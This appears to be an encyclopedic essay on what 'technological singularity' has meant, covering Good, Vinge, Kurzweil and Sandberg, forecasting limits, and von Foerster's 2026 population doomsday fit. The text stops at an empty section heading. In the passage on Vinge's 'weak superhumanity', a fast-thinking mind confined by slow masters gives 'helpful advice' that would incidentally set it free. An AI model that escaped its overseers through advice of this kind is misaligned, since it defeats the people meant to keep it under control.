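# Definitions of the technological singularity, and for whom the future becomes unpredictable

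## What "singularity" has meant, and what it takes to call something unpredictable

The technological singularity is a supposed future point or period at which technological change breaks with all earlier experience. Authors disagree about what would make it a break. Some define it as growth that keeps speeding up, others as the creation of a machine that can design machines better than itself, and others as a point past which nobody alive today could predict what happens. Accounts of the idea often begin with a sentence from an obituary.

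### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. In a tribute titled *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond that point, Ulam wrote, human affairs could not go on as people knew them.

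That sentence is the entire record of the remark. Ulam puts several of von Neumann's other sayings in quotation marks but not this one, so the wording is Ulam's own, and he does not make clear whether he or von Neumann supplied the image. The claim is that technology and ways of life are changing faster and faster, and that this trend looks as if it leads to a break. It includes no date. It also does not mention computers or intelligence, which will seem odd to readers of the later literature, since von Neumann worked on both. It does not imply that forecasts will fail, because human affairs could stop being what they were even if everybody saw the change coming.

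In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. In every neighbourhood of the point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. In this sense, the phrase suggests behaviour without a pattern rather than the upward-shooting curve most readers would imagine. One page later, Ulam says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function from the region where it is known into neighbouring regions. No continuation can give the function a value at an essential singularity. Ulam does not connect the two images, and a metaphor from a private conversation can support only limited conclusions. Still, the typed draft in the correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) has "analytic prolongation"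 where the printed version has the standard English term, so Ulam seems to have taken some care over the mathematics.

On the same page of the tribute, Ulam says that von Neumann's forecasts were mostly right about the political events that led to the Second World War and about military events during it. After the war, the same way of thinking led von Neumann to believe that another calamity was extremely likely, and almost at once, but he was wrong. Ulam suspects that he expected too much rationality from the people who cause historical events, perhaps under the influence of game theory.

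Von Neumann thought some things about the coming decades were foreseeable and others were not. In *Can we survive technology?*, published in *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) described a crisis in which technology, which had always eased its tensions by spreading over more territory, was running out of room on a finite earth. He expected the crisis to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and wrote that nobody could say when or how it would end. Yet he had no doubt that ten years of large-scale industrial effort would greatly improve the economics of nuclear reactors.

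The version of the singularity that depends on machines comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes three steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
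3. The better machines design better ones again. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

Most of the dispute is over the last step, because "better" does not entail "much better". A series of machines that reach one half, three quarters, seven eighths and so on of some ceiling keeps improving but never passes it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives a toy example in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). In a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, there is a perfect strategy, and no machine can play more intelligently than that, however fast it runs. He adds that whether intelligence appears bounded can depend on the scale. If perfect play counts as 1, the intelligence *I* of a program approaching perfect play never exceeds 1, but the same program's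 score on the scale 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity. Good's three steps leave open whether intelligence in the real world has a ceiling, and how far below it humans are.

Good also made forecasts, and they divide much as von Neumann's did. He believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess the principles on which later machines would work, since machines would design them. In a passage in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century and transform society in "an unimaginable way". The century ended without one. He treats unpredictability as a consequence of the explosion, not as part of the definition.

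### Nine meanings and three schools

In the following decades the word took on so many meanings that some critics wanted to drop it. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) lists nine meanings.

| | Label | What the singularity consists in |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
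| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves, in a strong feedback |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than humans come into existence |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| F | Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation |
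| G | Complexity disaster | Growing complexity brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and acceleration turns into slowing |
| I | Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time |

Only meaning E is about prediction. Meaning H, the inflexion point, is the opposite of meaning I, infinite progress, because growth begins to slow at an inflexion point. Sandberg doubts that many people believe in infinite progress. He regrets that the name "singularity" leads people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume every version needs an equation whose solution becomes infinite. He also notes that a singularity may be local (confined to one group) or global (spread across the whole economy), and fast or slow.

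Most of the nine definitions fall into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work). Sandberg credits this observation to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998 and to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky calls the groups schools and gives each a modest core claim and a strong one.

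The best-known member of the accelerating-change school is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests. Its strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions with fair precision. The event-horizon school, to which Yudkowsky assigns the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is named after the boundary in physics of a region from which no signal reaches an outside observer. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do without being as smart, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence-explosion school follows Good. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement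 of similar size, at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, until physical limits stop the process.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another, and he uses a forecast for 2099 as an example. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extending it from 2007, when he wrote, to 2099 gives 46 doublings, or a factor of about 70 trillion. Someone who holds the strong claim about smooth curves can forecast that number. But if machines smarter than people arrive well before 2099, someone who holds the strong event-horizon claim must say that no forecast can be trusted, because the forecaster would have to outguess the machines. On the strong explosion claim, the number is too low, because progress would have outpaced Moore's law soon after the machines arrived.

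The intelligence explosion and the event horizon also conflict in a less obvious way. Yudkowsky calls it a good bet that people with enhanced minds would use them to design the next enhancement. He is predicting what minds smarter than his own would do, so anyone who accepts the bet cannot also hold that such minds are absolutely unpredictable.

### The four parts of a claim about predictability

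A claim that something is predictable has four parts: an observer (the person, group or machine that makes the prediction), a quantity, a lead time, and a required accuracy. Changing any of them may change whether the claim is true. "The weather is unpredictable," for example, is neither true nor false until they are specified. A national weather service can predict tomorrow's noon temperature to within a couple of degrees. It cannot do so for a particular noon three months away, though it can estimate that month's average.

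The physics of chaotic systems puts all four into one formula. A system is chaotic when small errors about its present state grow exponentially. For such a system Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, give the time for which a prediction stays reliable as roughly

*T* = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in the observer's knowledge of the starting state, Δ is the largest error the observer will tolerate in the forecast, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose that errors double every day and that the starting error is a thousandth of the tolerable one. The forecast holds for about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten more days, to about twenty.

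Some physicists use a shorter estimate. *Measuring algorithmic complexity in chaotic lasers* (2019) gives the usual prediction horizon as 1/λ alone, about a day and a half in the example above. This formula doesn't depend on the observer, since it includes neither the quality of the measurements nor the tolerance. The paper warns that even this horizon is generally too long for real data because it ignores noise, and it adopts the practical rule of treating a measured series as random beyond a corrected horizon. "Random" here describes what can be done with a finite record, so an observer with a different record might set a different horizon.

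Limits of this kind can arise without a superhuman mind. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set the price and quantity of a product in repeated rounds. For some supply and demand curves, the sequence becomes chaotic, and small uncertainties about the market then grow exponentially. A prediction horizon becomes more likely as Hamacher varies the settings to imitate one product displacing another. This would be a case of meaning E produced by ordinary trade.

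The strong event-horizon claim applies to every human observer, every quantity, any lead time past the arrival of smarter minds, and any level of accuracy, so one counterexample would refute it. Hutter agrees that a society near a singularity would become incomprehensible to present-day humans, but he still expects some general aspects to be predictable. For instance, if an expanding machine civilisation turned ever more matter into computers, the speed of light would limit its expansion. This is still a forecast, despite its low accuracy, and it does not depend on guessing anyone's plans.

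### Worse, useless, impossible

Chaos theory supplies a tolerance for error and a rate at which errors grow. Forecasters of elections, inventions or wars usually have neither. They instead measure skill by how much smaller their error is than that of a simple baseline, such as "no change" or the past average.

The Brier score is the common measure of error for forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of a set of events and 80% of them happen, her squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 for the events that happen and 0.8² = 0.64 for the others, so her score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A baseline forecast of 50% for every event scores 0.25 whatever happens, so her skill relative to it is 1 − 0.16/0.25, or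 36%.

That figure depends heavily on the baseline. If anyone could have looked up that such events happen 80% of the time, the fair baseline is a forecast of 80% for every event, which also scores 0.16, so her skill is zero. To beat that baseline, she has to distinguish the more likely events from the less likely ones. Suppose she gives 95% to four fifths of them and 20% to the rest, and the events in each group happen at those rates. Her average forecast is still 80%, but her score falls to 0.07, and her skill against the stricter baseline is about 56%. Anyone who calls a field predictable or unpredictable should therefore say which baseline they are using.

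The arithmetic helps to separate three claims that discussions of the singularity often treat as one. The first is that forecasts get worse. If the forecaster scores 0.16 on events a month away and 0.21 on similar events a year away, her skill against the 50% baseline drops from 36% to 16%, but she still does better than the baseline. Faster technological change could easily cause such a drop without creating a real barrier to prediction.

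The claim that forecasts become no better than the baseline is a stronger one. If she scores 0.25 at five years, she has no skill at that range. A measurable prediction horizon is how far ahead an observer can predict a given quantity better than a simple baseline does. Hers is somewhere between one year and five. (Sandberg uses "prediction horizon" for an absolute barrier.) Skill can also be negative, when a forecaster is confidently wrong and would have scored better by saying 50%.

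Neither result shows that knowledge is impossible in principle. That claim covers every possible observer, so it needs an argument. A record of failed forecasts cannot establish it, because somebody with better data or a better theory might have succeeded. Chaos shows how much a claim about every possible observer can differ from one about observers with limited data. Cecconi and colleagues recall the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's view that a system's laws and exact present state determine every later state. This remains true of a deterministic chaotic system, but any observer with a finite measurement error loses the ability to forecast it.

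A breakdown in prediction also requires that forecasters had some skill to begin with. In a 1955 passage reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, von Neumann wrote that even modest technological changes transform political and social relationships, that people cannot know these transformations in advance, and that most first guesses about them are wrong. If he was right, most observers in 1955 already could not predict the social effects of technology, so a singularity could not make those effects unpredictable for them. It might still make prices, election results, or the performance of next year's computers unpredictable, since some observers have a record of beating a baseline on these.

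### How observers differ

Observers differ in information, reasoning ability and speed. Better information reduces the starting error δ in the formula for chaotic systems. Reasoning ability determines how much an observer can infer from the same information. If two people have identical weather maps but only one understands fronts, that person will forecast better. Speed matters because a forecast has to be ready before the event, so a program that needs thirty hours to compute tomorrow's weather cannot forecast it, even if its physics is good.

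Hutter shows that the effects of speeding up a thinker and speeding up its surroundings do not simply add up. If only the thinker speeds up, it can reason longer about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own thought. If only the surroundings speed up, the thinker receives more information for each decision but has less time to process it. If both speed up together, nothing changes for the thinker. The inhabitants of a simulated world running on ever faster computers would notice nothing unusual unless they could see outside, where everything would appear to slow down. Human observers outside would see the simulated world speed up until they could no longer understand it.

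Von Neumann explained in 1955 why faster technology had not yet had this effect. Most time scales, he wrote, depend on human reaction times and habits, so people had used faster machines to do larger things in the same time rather than the same things in less time. He expected nuclear war to be an exception, because even a minor invention might decide the outcome before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Hutter's simulated world has no human reaction times to limit the pace of change.

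Outsiders could record such a world for a while and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. How much they understood would depend on their reasoning ability. Hutter argues that if intelligence has an upper bound, minds that have reached it can differ only in speed and available information, and humans not far below it could follow the recording. He thinks humans are unlikely to be that close. Even if they are, they would understand only what had already happened, and the lag would keep them from predicting what came next.

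## Growth equations that become infinite at a finite date

In mathematics, a finite-time singularity is a date at which the solution of a growth equation becomes infinite. The date depends only on the equation and its starting value, so this meaning of "singularity" does not involve an observer.

### How the exponent decides

The simplest equation of this kind is

d*x*/d*t* = *g* · *x*^φ

Here *x* is whatever grows (people, output, knowledge), *t* is time in years and *g* sets how fast *x* grows. The exponent φ determines how strongly growth depends on the current value of *x*. With φ = 0, *x* grows by the same amount every year. With φ = 1, growth is proportional to *x*, as with compound interest. With φ = 2, doubling *x* makes it grow four times as fast.

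To solve the equation, move every *x* to one side and integrate. For φ = 1 the result is the exponential *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · e^(*gt*), where *x*₀ is the starting value. It doubles every ln 2/*g* years for ever, so no date on it is special. For any other φ the result is

*x*(*t*) = [*x*₀^(1−φ) − (φ − 1) · *g* · *t*]^(−1/(φ−1))

When φ is above 1, the bracket starts out positive and shrinks steadily towards zero. Because *x* is the bracket raised to a negative power, *x* becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at

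*t*\* = *x*₀^(1−φ) / ((φ − 1) · *g*)

If *g* = 0.02 and *x*₀ = 1, then φ = 2 gives *x* = 50/(50 − *t*), which becomes infinite at year 50. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years. Growth whose doubling time shrinks like this is called hyperbolic. In year 49, *x* is 50, while exponential growth with the same *g* gives about 2.7. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. In year 10 their values are 1.25 and 1.22, a difference smaller than the errors in most historical data.

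The date is very sensitive to φ. With the same *g* and *x*₀, the solution becomes infinite in year 100 if the exponent is 1.5, year 500 if it is 1.1, and year 5,000 if it is 1.01. Other equations have solutions that grow faster than an exponential but never reach infinity. Sandberg describes several that the roboticist Hans Moravec explored. If growth equals *x* · (1 + ln *x*), the solution is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the solution becomes infinite at a finite date. Past data would have to be very good to distinguish these two cases.

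### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Newspapers and magazines around the world reported on the article, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026).

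Their argument began with fruit flies. Flies in a bottle compete for food, so the more there are, the more slowly their number grows, until it levels off. Humans can talk to one another and work together. A larger population might therefore be better at overcoming hazards, and its growth rate might rise with its size. The three authors made the growth rate proportional to a power of the population, which is the equation above with φ greater than 1. They then fitted it by least squares to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The exponent came out at about 2.01, almost the same as in the worked example, and the fitted curve was

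*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

with *t* as the calendar year. As a rule of thumb, world population is about 180 billion divided by the number of years left. The typical gap between the data and the curve was 7%. The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, but the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the Friday was decoration.

The table compares the formula with the United Nations series and a simple baseline, in which population keeps growing from its 1960 level at the average rate of the 1950s, about 1.9% a year. Figures are in billions, for 1 July of each year.

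| Year | 1960 formula | Steady 1.9% growth | UN series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.34 | 5.33 |
| 1998 | 6.52 | 6.21 | 6.01 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 9.44 | 7.89 |
| 2026 | 479 | 10.6 | 8.30 (projection) |

The last column comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which reproduces the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*. The UN Population Division still featured that edition as its flagship report in October 2026. The UN projection for the day was about 8.33 billion people.

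IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) credits the formula with forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s that were closer than many demographers' projections. But a simple baseline, steady growth at the rate of the 1950s, was closer to the truth than the formula in 1980, 1990, 1998, 2020 and 2026. The formula was closer only for a few years around the point where its curve crosses the real one. This comparison slightly favors the baseline, which starts from a modern estimate for 1960 that nobody had at the time, but the baseline also comes closer if one compares only growth since 1960. So the formula had almost no forecasting skill, in the sense of beating a simple rule, even during the decades when it looked good.

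In the UN series, the formula's prediction overtook the real population around the end of 1993, almost halfway between the article's publication and its doomsday. IBTimes UK also gives 1993, but in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms shows the population still above the prediction in 1994. The two curves differ by less than 1% near the crossing, so slightly different population estimates can change the date.

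The formula's prediction of the growth rate failed two decades before its prediction of the total population. According to the formula, the growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the population becomes infinite: 1.5% in 1960, 3.5% in 1998 and 268% in mid-2026. The actual rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times, and was below the formula's from about 1974. The total stayed close to the formula's curve for another twenty years only because it had risen above the curve in the 1960s.

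The mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen told *Popular Science* that von Foerster's picture had been right but stopped being right just as he presented it, which nobody could have known in 1960, according to the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*. It stopped being right because women began having fewer children. The demographer Frank Swiaczny puts the world average at four per woman in the mid-1970s and about 2.2 now, in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) notes that in dozens of countries the worry has moved from overpopulation to falling birth rates. Growth had stopped rising with population size, and without that feedback the equation has no singularity.

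It is unclear how far von Foerster believed in his date. MacEachern, who used his archive, notes that he had trained as a magician and never stepped out of character, even when he defended the article in letters to *Science*. An early draft had humanity "choke" to death, while the published version has it squeezed to death. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha discussed the article with von Foerster and reports in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha was replying to a retrospective by Javier Birchenall in *Science*, which he thinks reads the article too literally. He says its larger point was that extrapolation fails in systems that regulate themselves, and that people ought to regulate population before the limits of a finite planet do. The article's ending supports him, since it proposes a "peoplo-stat", a sort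 of thermostat for population, which would hold families to a little over two children. Even if Rocha is right, other people were wrong to use the curve as a forecast.

The article jokingly calculates that Charlemagne, with the population figures he could have had, would have predicted doomsday correctly to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and its own authors to within about 10. These shrinking margins measure only the spread of answers under one assumed equation. They don't show that foresight improves with information, since nothing happened on the date towards which the answers converge.

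### Later fits

The economist Michael Kremer derived the squared law in 1993 from a model of population and technology. In Sandberg's account of the model, output depends on technology and labour, and population grows until output per head falls to subsistence. Technology improves in proportion to both its current level and the number of people who might have ideas. Better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas. Combining the equations gives population growth proportional to the square of population, so φ = 2. Kremer tested this against history and found that the percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to population. The assumption that output per head stays at subsistence failed in the twentieth century. Once output per head can rise above that level, better technology no longer has to mean more people.

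The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) made a more elaborate attempt in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, using UN population estimates for the years 0 to 1998. The data had so few points and such large fluctuations that many curves fit almost equally well. They therefore fixed a candidate date first, then plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time remaining. Growth towards infinity at that date is a straight line on such a plot. Dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the recent acceleration. When they left the date free, the best fit was 2078. Adding a term for oscillations that get faster as the date approaches cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date to 2056. Refitting with points added or removed gave their headline result, 2052 ± 10 years, but the data ending in 1970 gave a noticeably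 different date.

They found a similar date, 2053, in the Dow Jones share index from 1790 onwards. According to that fit, the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised treating extrapolations close to the singularity with great caution. The index ended 2020 a little above 30,000. Their population fit without oscillations implies growth by a factor of about 2.3 between 1998 and 2026, compared with 1.4 in the UN series.

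The margins of error are also somewhat suspect. The 1960 forecast was 2026.87 ± 5.5 and the 2001 forecast was 2052 ± 10, so the two ranges do not overlap. The plain fit to the 2001 data gives 2078, which lies outside both. Such margins measure only how tightly the data cluster around a curve of the assumed kind, so they leave out the chance that the assumption is wrong.

A sequence of exponentials fits the history of world output at least as well as a hyperbola does. In work from 1998 to 2000, the economist Robin Hanson used the same estimates by Bradford DeLong that Johansen and Sornette used, but extended them back two million years. In Sandberg's summary, Hanson fitted one exponential each for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. A hyperbola fitted worse. Over a long time span, three increasingly steep exponentials look like a single curve rising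 to infinity, but none of them becomes infinite at a finite date. Hanson suggested that a fourth growth mode might begin some time in the twenty-first century if each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings. If growth then sped up by as much as it did in the last two transitions, output would double every week or two, which would be unprecedented but still finite.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) added random shocks at every moment to a hyperbolic growth equation and fitted it to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model gives a range of possible dates for output becoming infinite, with a median of 2047. The range represents the uncertainty better than a single date would, but like the other margins of error, it depends on the choice of equation. This is the second fit to give a date around 2050, but the agreement is weaker evidence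 than it seems because both fits use similar reconstructions of history, in which the ancient figures are largely guesswork.

Whether something other than births could restart the feedback remains an open question. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that population growth used to supply the researchers, that its slowdown cancelled the singularity, and that AI might revive the singularity by turning money into researchers. Sandberg describes an extension of Kremer's model that allows for this, in which research draws on capital and earlier ideas as well as labour. If the returns to capital and ideas are high enough, output becomes infinite at a finite date even when population stays constant.

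Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had written a version for machines in 1985. It starts when machines reach roughly human ability in research. From then on, money buys artificial computer scientists, and the price of computing falls faster as the combined community of people and machines grows. Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first. If a year's spending at starting prices adds as much capacity as the whole human research community has, the curve becomes infinite in under five years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and at a hundredth about twenty-one, so a hundredfold cut in the budget lengthens the wait less than fivefold. These figures come from assumptions, not data, and the model omits slow steps such as building chip factories.

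### The objection that nothing is infinite

No population, output or stock of knowledge can be infinite, which is an obvious objection to all these curves. Some economists therefore require growth theories to avoid infinite values. Sandberg cites a paper in which an equation for knowledge is acceptable only if knowledge neither becomes infinite nor starts from zero at a finite date. An exponent φ above 1 violates the first condition and an exponent below 1 violates the second, so the paper concludes that φ must equal 1 and knowledge must grow exponentially.

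Taken that strictly, the objection also rules out exponential growth. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds that. A population of 8.3 billion growing by 1% a year would outweigh the earth in about 3,000 years, but nobody distrusts a 1% growth forecast for next year for that reason. The objection assumes that an equation has to hold for all time, and hardly any equation about people does. For example, when von Foerster and his colleagues ran their own formula backwards, it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

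The usual reply is that the model stops applying where it gives an infinite value. Johansen and Sornette say singularities are idealisations that don't exist in nature but signal a coming change of regime. Sandberg compares them to the singularities in theories of gravity, which show the limits of those theories but don't make the theories useless for studying planets. Near the predicted date, some factor that the equation leaves out must start to determine growth.

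This is right, but whether anything abrupt happens near the date depends on how far away the neglected limit is, as a small change to the worked example shows. Multiplying the growth term by (1 − *x*/*K*) makes growth stop when *x* reaches a ceiling *K*. If *K* = 100, the new curve follows the old one closely for 45 years, then climbs from 10 to 50 in about five years, reaches 99 by year 54 and flattens out. *x* no longer becomes infinite, but it still changes abruptly around year 50. If *K* = 4, nothing in particular happens in year 50. Percentage growth peaks around year 39, *x* is 2.5 in year 50, and the curve takes almost another half-century to come close to 4.

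World population has behaved much more like the second case. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, 3.4 times the population of 1960. Sandberg also describes a model by the physicist Sergei Kapitza, who kept growth driven by the square of population but allowed for the limits of human reproduction. This removes the singularity, and growth in the model begins to slow in 2000. In the UN data, the largest yearly increase was 93.7 million people, in 1990.

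Johansen and Sornette knew that growth was already slowing, and they treat the slowdown as evidence for their prediction. In their data the growth rate peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their critical date of 2052. They argue that friction and finite size smooth out every real singularity, and that 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so humanity may already have entered the transition. This makes the date nearly impossible to refute, because both continued acceleration and deceleration would count as confirmation. And if the change of regime can begin 80 years early, the date gives little guidance about when to expect any particular change.

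### Infinity and unpredictability

If a quantity did follow a hyperbolic curve, an observer who knew *x*₀, *g* and φ exactly could predict its value at every moment before *t*\*. After *t*\*, the equation with φ = 2 gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population. The equation is then no longer useful, but an observer with a better one could continue predicting.

Hyperbolic growth magnifies an observer's measurement errors. In the example with φ = 2, an observer who overestimates the starting value by 1% will forecast 99 for year 49, when the true figure is 50. Her forecasts stay within 10% of the true figure for about 44.6 of the 50 years. If she measures the starting value a thousand times more accurately, they stay within 10% until two days before year 50. Better measurement can bring this limit as close to year 50 as she likes, but not past it.

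Unlike these growth equations, chaotic systems need never become infinite and have no final date, but an observer can still forecast them only up to a time *T* = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ) ahead. Because *T* depends on the logarithm of her starting error δ, every thousandfold improvement in measurement extends her forecast by the same amount, about twenty days if errors double every two days.

A population with a strict ceiling can behave like this. Let *x* be its size as a share of the ceiling, and let each generation follow from the last by the rule

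next *x* = 4 · *x* · (1 − *x*)

In the population model *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), a small population multiplies quickly and a crowded one collapses, but *x* always stays between 0 and 1. If we write *x* as the squared sine of an angle, each generation doubles the angle and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so a forecast that starts with an error of one part in a million is useless after twenty generations. This bounded population is much harder to forecast than the one growing toward infinity.

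The date at which a curve becomes infinite is the same for every observer, while a horizon set by chaos depends on the observer's instruments and tolerance for error. Von Foerster's formula failed because it assumed that more people would always mean faster growth, not because of chaos or the infinite value in its curve. Perfect census figures for every year up to 1960 would have reduced the measurement error δ to zero, but the formula would still have put the population of 2020 far too high.

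## Vinge's barrier to prediction and Kurzweil's dated forecast

The two best-known futurist definitions do not require anything to become infinite. Vinge (2005) said this in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, and Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, that growth rates would be extreme but finite. The two men disagree about how much people can foresee. Vinge put a barrier to prediction at the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. Kurzweil also expects such minds, but he gives the singularity a date and a size and describes life after it.

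### From faster simulation to faster progress

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium, named four ways in which technology might produce intelligence greater than human:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
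- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge saw the variety of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence. If each of the four had a 30% chance of success and they were independent, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would succeed. But three of the four depend largely on better hardware, as he noted, so a stall in hardware progress could block all three.

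Vinge argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which takes whole lifetimes to test each variation in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would speed up progress again, including progress in building more intelligent machines. Vinge expected developments that people had thought were a million years away to arrive in the next century. He doesn't discuss how much a simulator must already know about the world before a simulation can replace a trial. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

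Vinge calls superintelligence that comes only from faster thinking "weak superhumanity". He imagines a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner.

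Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind. Vinge finds it hard to say what such a mind would be like, but he doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. By analogy, a human mind might never reach some of the insights of a strongly superhuman one, however long it had.

A weakly superhuman mind, like Hutter's simulated world, would run too fast for people to predict, but they could understand a recording of it afterwards. If the mind were strongly superhuman, even a recording might not help. Vinge's argument for rapid progress is about running simulations faster, so it needs only weak superhumanity, but his claim that people must discard their models seems to need the strong kind. He may have seen this, because he thought the best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about strong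 superhumanity.

Yudkowsky's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats unpredictability as the original meaning of "singularity" because Vinge coined the word. But in his 1993 essay, Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and later in the essay he said the same of the "intellectual runaway". He thought that without superhuman minds, progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. The essay therefore treats unpredictability as a result of superintelligence, produced through the runaway.

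### How much Vinge said people could not know

Vinge first used the term on a panel in 1982 and put it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he compares the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and expects the world to "pass far beyond our understanding". In a 2001 interview quoted in the same entry, he explained that once the creative impetus no longer came from people, the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

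The strength of Vinge's claim varies from one text to another. He told *Wired* in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", according to Elon University's collection of predictions. In 2005 he claimed only that what follows is less knowable and less predictable than earlier technological advances were. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) returns to a strong version, in which later events are as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". A single good forecast would refute the 1995 claim, while many would be consistent with the 2005 one. Even Vinge's best-known sentence has two versions. In the one printed in *Whole Earth Review*, where the essay appeared as *Technological Singularity*, people must discard "our old models", and the word "old" leaves room for new ones. The difference may be only an editor's change.

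Vinge thought that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effects. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do, and they had once set their fantasies about it millions of years ahead. Over the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire of a few planets now seemed to belong to a time after humans. Vinge had written in *Omni* that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

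This is weak evidence for a barrier to prediction. A novelist has to imagine a whole world in detail, with characters readers can follow, which is much harder than forecasting one quantity. The writers also had no record of success to lose, since nobody could check stories set millions of years ahead. They lost confidence in their own extrapolations, but many kept writing about the distant future. Vinge estimated in 2005 that about half of modern interstellar adventures had post-human or transhuman players in the background, and he noted that some authors raised the subject only to explain why they could keep it partly offstage.

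### A date for the barrier

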